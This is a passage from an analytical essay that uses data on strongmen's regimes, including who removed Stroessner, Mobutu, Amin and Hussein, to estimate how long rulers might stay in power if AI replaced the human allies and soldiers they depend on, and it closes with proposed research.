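Some rulers, such as Saddam Hussein, Muammar Gaddafi and Joseph Stalin, came close to removing the threat from insiders without AI. They killed, jailed or exiled the colleagues who could have challenged them and filled the remaining posts with dependants. None of the three fell to his inner circle. Svolik notes that a foreign occupier brought down Hussein, an uprising brought down Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

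The pattern is broader than those three. Geddes and colleagues found that insurgents, uprisings or invaders removed military strongmen more often than they removed juntas or civilian dictators. The table lists some of the best-known strongmen whose regimes began with a coup.

| Ruler | In power | Who removed him |
|---|---|---|
| Alfredo Stroessner, Paraguay | 1954–1989 | General Andrés Rodríguez, a long-time ally |
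| Mobutu Sese Seko, Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) | 1965–1997 | Rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda |
| Jean-Bédel Bokassa, Central African Republic | 1966–1979 | French troops |
| Muammar Gaddafi, Libya | 1969–2011 | Rebels with NATO air support |
| Siad Barre, Somalia | 1969–1991 | Rebels |
| Idi Amin, Uganda | 1971–1979 | The Tanzanian army and Ugandan exiles |
| Saddam Hussein, Iraq | 1979–2003 | An American-led invasion |

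Stroessner's overthrow suggests that no ruler is ever fully safe from his allies. Rodríguez had supported him for decades, and their families were related by marriage, but when a faction of the ruling party tried to push Rodríguez aside, he sent tanks against Stroessner.

Personalist regimes also last longer than military ones, though by less than the simple calculation predicts. In Geddes's figures, 35 percent of military regimes fell in a five-year period, compared with 20 percent of personalist ones. At constant rates, they would last about 12 and 22 years on average. That makes the personalist average roughly twice as long, whereas removing insiders in the simple calculation tripled the average. The formula also gives about a doubling if a quarter of the insider risk returns, but the match is weak evidence because the personalist group includes civilians and most of its rulers still faced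 some danger from insiders.

The comparison also makes strongmen look more durable than they are, because a ruler has to survive for some time before he can subdue his allies. It is fairer to count only the years after he has done so. Gaddafi defeated a coup by members of his own ruling council in 1975 and lasted another 36 years. Saddam Hussein purged his party's leadership in July 1979, within days of becoming president, and lasted nearly 24. Stalin lived for about 15 years after his great purges. These are long spells, but the three men are not a representative sample, because they are famous partly for having lasted.

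A ruler without strong allies can endanger himself by starting wars. Geddes and colleagues cite the political scientist Jessica Weeks's finding that military strongmen start more wars than juntas or civilian strongmen do. Unlike the other members of a junta, a strongman's subordinates cannot veto a reckless war. Amin's troops invaded Tanzania in 1978, and the Tanzanian army drove him out the next year. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 and remained in conflict with the United States for the rest of his rule.

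This violates the assumption that the causes are independent. Foreign governments account for about 1 percentage point of a coup leader's yearly risk of losing power. If the loss of restraint tripled that risk, his average time in office without insiders would be under 13 years instead of 17.

Strongmen also have more to fear from leaving office. In Geddes and colleagues' data, 69 percent of personalist dictators went into exile, went to prison or died violently after losing power, compared with 37 percent of the leaders of dominant-party regimes. This helps explain why strongmen seldom negotiate their departure, and it suggests that a ruler who relied on AI would rarely leave voluntarily. That is a reason to prefer the third row of the table on unforced exits over the second.

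Rulers' own mistakes cause many of these endings. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and concluded that theories in which rulers deliberately share or give up power fit at most about a third of them. It attributes most of the rest to rulers' errors, such as starting a war or calling a vote and losing it. Allies who can say no may prevent some of these mistakes. Even so, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), writing about Vladimir Putin after the invasion of Ukraine, note that many autocrats have kept power despite economic problems and significant opposition.

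These cases are an imperfect guide to AI. Strongmen had subdued their generals, but they still needed soldiers. Mobutu's unpaid army mostly looted and fled as the rebels advanced in 1997, and part of Gaddafi's army changed sides in 2011. With machines that would not flee or change sides, both men would have been harder to remove. Many strongmen had also kept their armies weak or divided for fear of a coup, which helped rebels and invaders. A ruler who trusted his machines could keep a strong army without that fear.

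On the other hand, men who defeat all their rivals tend to be unusually skilful, and AI might keep a much less able ruler in office long enough to make worse mistakes. Unlike the strongmen's enemies, a future ruler's enemies may well have AI of their own.

Researchers could study part of this now. Geddes and colleagues already record signs of a dictator's power over his officers. For each ruler who subdued his allies, researchers could find the year he did so, compare him with rulers who had held office just as long without doing so, and record who eventually removed each of them. That would give a fair estimate of how much longer rulers last if they subdue their allies, and of which dangers grow as a result.

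It would not separate the effect of losing human allies from the effect of still needing human soldiers. To do that, researchers would need to measure what share of a regime's fighting and policing is done by machines, how many people could stop those machines from working, and whether soldiers' refusals still bring rulers down as that share rises. Myanmar's army would be an early case, since it relies on aircraft and drones but still conscripts men to hold ground.
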